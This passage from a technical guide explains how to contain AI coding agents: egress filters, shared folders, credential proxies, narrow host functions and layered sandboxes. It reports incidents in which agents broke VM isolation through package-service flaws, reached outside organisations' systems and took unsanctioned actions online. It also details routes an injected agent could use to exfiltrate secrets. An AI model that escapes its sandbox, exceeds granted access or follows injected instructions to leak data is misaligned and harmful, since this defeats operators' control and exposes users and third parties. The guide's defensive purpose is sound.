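Task A needs packages from the internet, so the operator has to open a channel. Egress rules limit where traffic can go, and an operator can write them at three levels of detail.

An address rule compares each packet's destination IP address with a list. The host's firewall can do this quickly for any kind of traffic. But large hosting companies put many unrelated websites behind the same addresses, and a site's address can change without notice.

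Filtering connections by host name usually requires a proxy, a program outside the sandbox that makes connections on its behalf. For example, the agent's program requests a connection to `pypi.org`, Python's package server. The proxy finds the name on its list of allowed hosts, looks up the address itself, and passes the encrypted traffic through without decrypting it. The operator must also stop the sandbox from looking up arbitrary names, because a program can send data out by hiding it in the names it looks up.

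A rule based on URL paths can allow one repository on github.com and refuse the others. Encryption hides the path, so a proxy that enforces such a rule, like Sandlock's, must decrypt each request. This works only with programs that accept the proxy's certificate. Decryption also exposes every password and page to the proxy in plain text, so the proxy becomes part of the trusted code.

Suppose an injected instruction makes the agent send out a password file during task A. The operator's rules allow connections to the package server and the shop's repository on github.com.

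| Destination of the file | Rule by address | Rule by host name | Rule by web path |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| The attacker's own server | Blocked | Blocked | Blocked |
| Another site at the same address as an allowed one | Allowed | Blocked | Blocked |
| The attacker's repository on github.com | Allowed | Allowed | Blocked |
| A public comment in the shop's own repository | Allowed | Allowed | Allowed if the agent may post comments |

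An allowed site can receive stolen data because many people have accounts there, and a rule that allows the site doesn't control which account gets the file. Restricting the path as well limits where the agent can upload, but it doesn't block uploads to the place where the agent is supposed to work.

Allowing only downloads is safer, but a page request can still carry data out in its web address. A private login key in a common modern format is about 400 characters long and fits in one request. An attacker still has to see what the site received, so a package server run by a trusted organisation is a safer destination than a site that hosts anyone's content.

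Limits on the volume of outgoing data protect large collections better than small secrets. At one megabyte a day, a ten-gigabyte customer database would take more than 27 years to leave, while the login key would go out in the first second. A small gap in a rule is also more dangerous when the agent works for days. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) points out that persistence gives a model more opportunities to take unwanted actions.

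The agent must not be able to change or bypass the network rules. All traffic from a virtual machine passes through its simulated network card, so the host can filter it even if the agent has full rights in the guest. A proxy setting inside the guest isn't enough, because a hostile program can ignore it, so the host must also block every route except the proxy.

Monty's operator can avoid writing general egress rules by providing a function such as `get_weather(city)`, which builds the web address itself. The agent's code then controls only the name of the city. But if the function accepts any text as a city, the code can send out 400 characters of a login key instead. The function should check the name against a list of cities, or at least reject long names.

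#### When the permitted service has faults

Companies often run an internal package server that downloads software from the internet and passes it to sandboxes. The sandboxes then need no internet access, but the server does, so a fault in it can give sandboxed agents a way out. In OpenAI's July 2026 incident, according to OpenAI's technical report, agents broke isolation by gaining control of the virtual machine around their sandbox, and got past network control by reaching the internet through previously unknown flaws in the internal package service. Willison (2026) identifies the service as JFrog's Artifactory and says the release notes for version 7.161.15 list eight CVEs.

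Artifactory was an allowed destination, so an egress filter would not have blocked traffic to it. An operator who allows such a service has to treat it as trusted code, keep it updated, and limit the service's own internet access.

### A sound virtual machine with an open network

A virtual machine with no faults in its trusted code can still leak data if it has unrestricted internet access. If the operator copies the shop's repository into it, along with a sample of real customer records for the tests, an injected instruction can make the agent upload those records. The developer's other files stay safe and the host runs normally, but the attacker keeps a copy of the records even after the virtual machine is deleted.

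A virtual machine doesn't protect other organisations from an agent that has internet access. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) reports that Claude models gained unauthorised access to three organisations' systems during security tests without breaking the isolation. It attributes the incidents to a configuration mistake that left internet access open.

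Operators can also leave a connection open deliberately. The UK AI Security Institute, a government body, gave agents open internet access in a test. OpenAI reports that GPT-5.6 Sol, which had no explicit instructions on how it could use the connection, took unsanctioned actions on outside services. Instructions might have prevented this, but a hijacked agent may ignore them, so the operator still needs a network rule.

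Operators can catch accidental openings by trying a few forbidden addresses from inside the sandbox before the agent starts. *The Balkanization of Execution-Security Research for AI Coding Agents* (2026) describes a more systematic test called SandboxEval. It checks whether a system for evaluating AI models allows data leaks, unauthorised file changes or unwanted network access while model-written code runs.

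The surest protection for the customer records is to keep them out of the virtual machine. Most tests work as well with invented customers.

### Shared folders

At the host boundary, Prasakis is meant to protect the host's running programs and only the files that the user hasn't mounted in the sandbox. Shared folders are therefore unprotected, and data can pass through them in both directions.

The agent can read everything in a shared project folder, including secrets the developer has forgotten. Many projects keep passwords in a settings file that Git ignores. A fresh copy made with Git leaves this file out, but sharing the project folder includes it. Making the folder read-only prevents the agent from changing the file but not from reading it and sending its contents elsewhere.

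The agent can leave files in the project folder for programs on the host to act on, such as Git hooks. It can also leave a symbolic link to the developer's folder of login keys. The link leads nowhere inside the guest, which has no such folder, but if a program on the host later follows it while publishing the project, the real keys are published too. None of this breaches the virtual machine's boundary, so the host's programs need their own protection. They should refuse links that lead out of the project, and the developer should review the agent's changes before running anything from the folder.

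A controller that intercepts file requests can share less than a whole folder. In task B, it can give the agent a copy of `server.conf` with a placeholder instead of the database password. The agent doesn't need the password to change a timeout. When the controller saves the edited file, it must put the real password back, or the shop will lose its database connection. The owner of a virtual machine can prepare such a copy by hand, but has to know in advance which files contain secrets.

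### Credentials outside the sandbox

An agent often needs to use an access key but almost never needs to see it. A credential proxy keeps the key outside the sandbox and adds it to requests on their way out:

1. The operator stores the key in the proxy and specifies the service it belongs to. The sandbox gets a meaningless placeholder.
2. The agent's program sends a request to that service with the placeholder where the key would go.
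3. The proxy checks the destination, replaces the placeholder with the real key, and sends the request over an encrypted connection.
4. The proxy returns the service's answer to the sandbox, after removing the key if the answer repeats it.

SideKernel protects the agent's own login this way. The proxy must check each request's destination before adding the key. Otherwise, the agent could leak the key by sending a request to an attacker's server.

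A credential proxy can also close one of the gaps in egress rules. An injected instruction may contain the attacker's own key for an allowed service, so the agent's upload goes to an allowed site but ends up in the attacker's account. The proxy can prevent this by removing every key from outgoing requests and adding only the operator's.

The agent can still misuse a key that it can't see. If the key permits deleting the shop's customer database, a hijacked agent can send the deletion request, and the proxy will add the key. The proxy only prevents the attacker from stealing the key and using it later, so the operator also needs a key with few permissions or a proxy that refuses certain requests.

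The same limit applies to logging in to a server in task B. A program outside the sandbox can hold the private key and answer the server's challenge for the agent. This keeps the key safe, but the agent still gets a login with all the rights of that account.

### Host functions that do too much

Suppose Monty's interpreter has no faults, and the operator adds a function `fetch(url)` that downloads any web page. The agent's code can send data to any site by putting it in the URL. Because the function runs outside the sandbox on the operator's network, it may also open internal pages closed to outsiders, such as the administration page of the company's database. A virtual machine with well-chosen egress rules would leak less than this fault-free interpreter with `fetch`.

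Narrower functions can have the same problem. Suppose the operator writes a function, `restart_service(name)`, that inserts the name into a shell command. A hostile program can pass a name that contains a second command, and the shell runs both. The function should accept only names from a fixed list and start the restart program directly instead of through a shell.

Two functions that each look reasonable may still leak data in combination. An agent might use `get_customer(number)` to answer a question about an order and `send_email(address, text)` to send the answer. An attacker who injects an instruction could make the agent use both to email the whole customer list to a stranger, one record at a time. Testing each function separately wouldn't reveal the problem, because each works as intended. The operator could make the first function return only the order's status instead of the full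 record, and let the second email only the customer who asked.

### Combining layers

An operator can combine the two approaches by running a restricted interpreter inside a virtual machine, with an egress filter and a credential proxy outside both. The table shows how the first part of this setup, running Monty in a virtual machine, changes what leaks.

| Leak | Monty alone | Virtual machine alone | Monty inside a virtual machine |
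| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Fault in Monty's interpreter | The attacker gets an ordinary program's rights on the host | Does not arise | The attacker reaches only the guest |
| Fault in KVM that requires full rights in the guest | Does not arise | The attacker can reach the host | The attacker must first break Monty and gain full rights in the guest |
| Broad host function that runs on the host | Data leaks | Does not arise | Data leaks |
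| Upload to an allowed site | Possible if a host function permits it | Possible | Possible if a host function permits it |

Running Monty inside a virtual machine helps with faults in either one. If an attacker breaks Monty, the virtual machine still contains them, and Monty denies ordinary agent code the rights in the guest that it would need to exploit Januscape or Zapscape.

The risk from a broad host function depends on where it runs. If `read_file(path)` runs in the guest, it can read only the guest's files. If it runs on the host, the agent's request leaves the virtual machine through an approved channel, and the function reads the host's disk as it would without the virtual machine. An operator who adds a virtual machine to Monty should therefore move the functions inside it too, leaving outside only those that need a secret or the real server.

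Monty can't start the compilers and tests for task A, but gVisor can be used inside the virtual machine instead. An agent with full privileges in gVisor's emulated system doesn't have them over the guest's kernel, so it would have to compromise the Sentry before it could attack KVM. Adding gVisor slows system calls and gives the operator one more component to update.

Layers multiply an attacker's difficulty only if they fail independently. Suppose an attacker has a 1% chance of breaking each of two layers. If the layers fail independently, the attacker breaks both one time in 10,000. But if one stolen administrator's password opens both, the second layer adds no protection. After its July incident, OpenAI set out to prevent this kind of shared failure. *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) describes more isolated sandboxes and network controls meant to ensure that compromising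 a single workload or supporting service doesn't by itself give access to the internet.

This arithmetic doesn't apply to open channels, because an agent can upload data to an allowed site without breaking any layer. Having a person review outgoing data also helps little if that person approves nearly everything. An operator can narrow the channel, give the agent less private data, or split the job so that the code that reads private data has no outside connection.

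Even then, the agent's answer has to leave the sandbox. In task C the answer is only a short summary, but it can contain a web address with private data in it. If the program that displays the summary automatically loads an image from that address, the data goes to whoever runs the site. The display program sends that request from outside the sandbox, where neither the interpreter nor the virtual machine can block it, so the program must not load such images.
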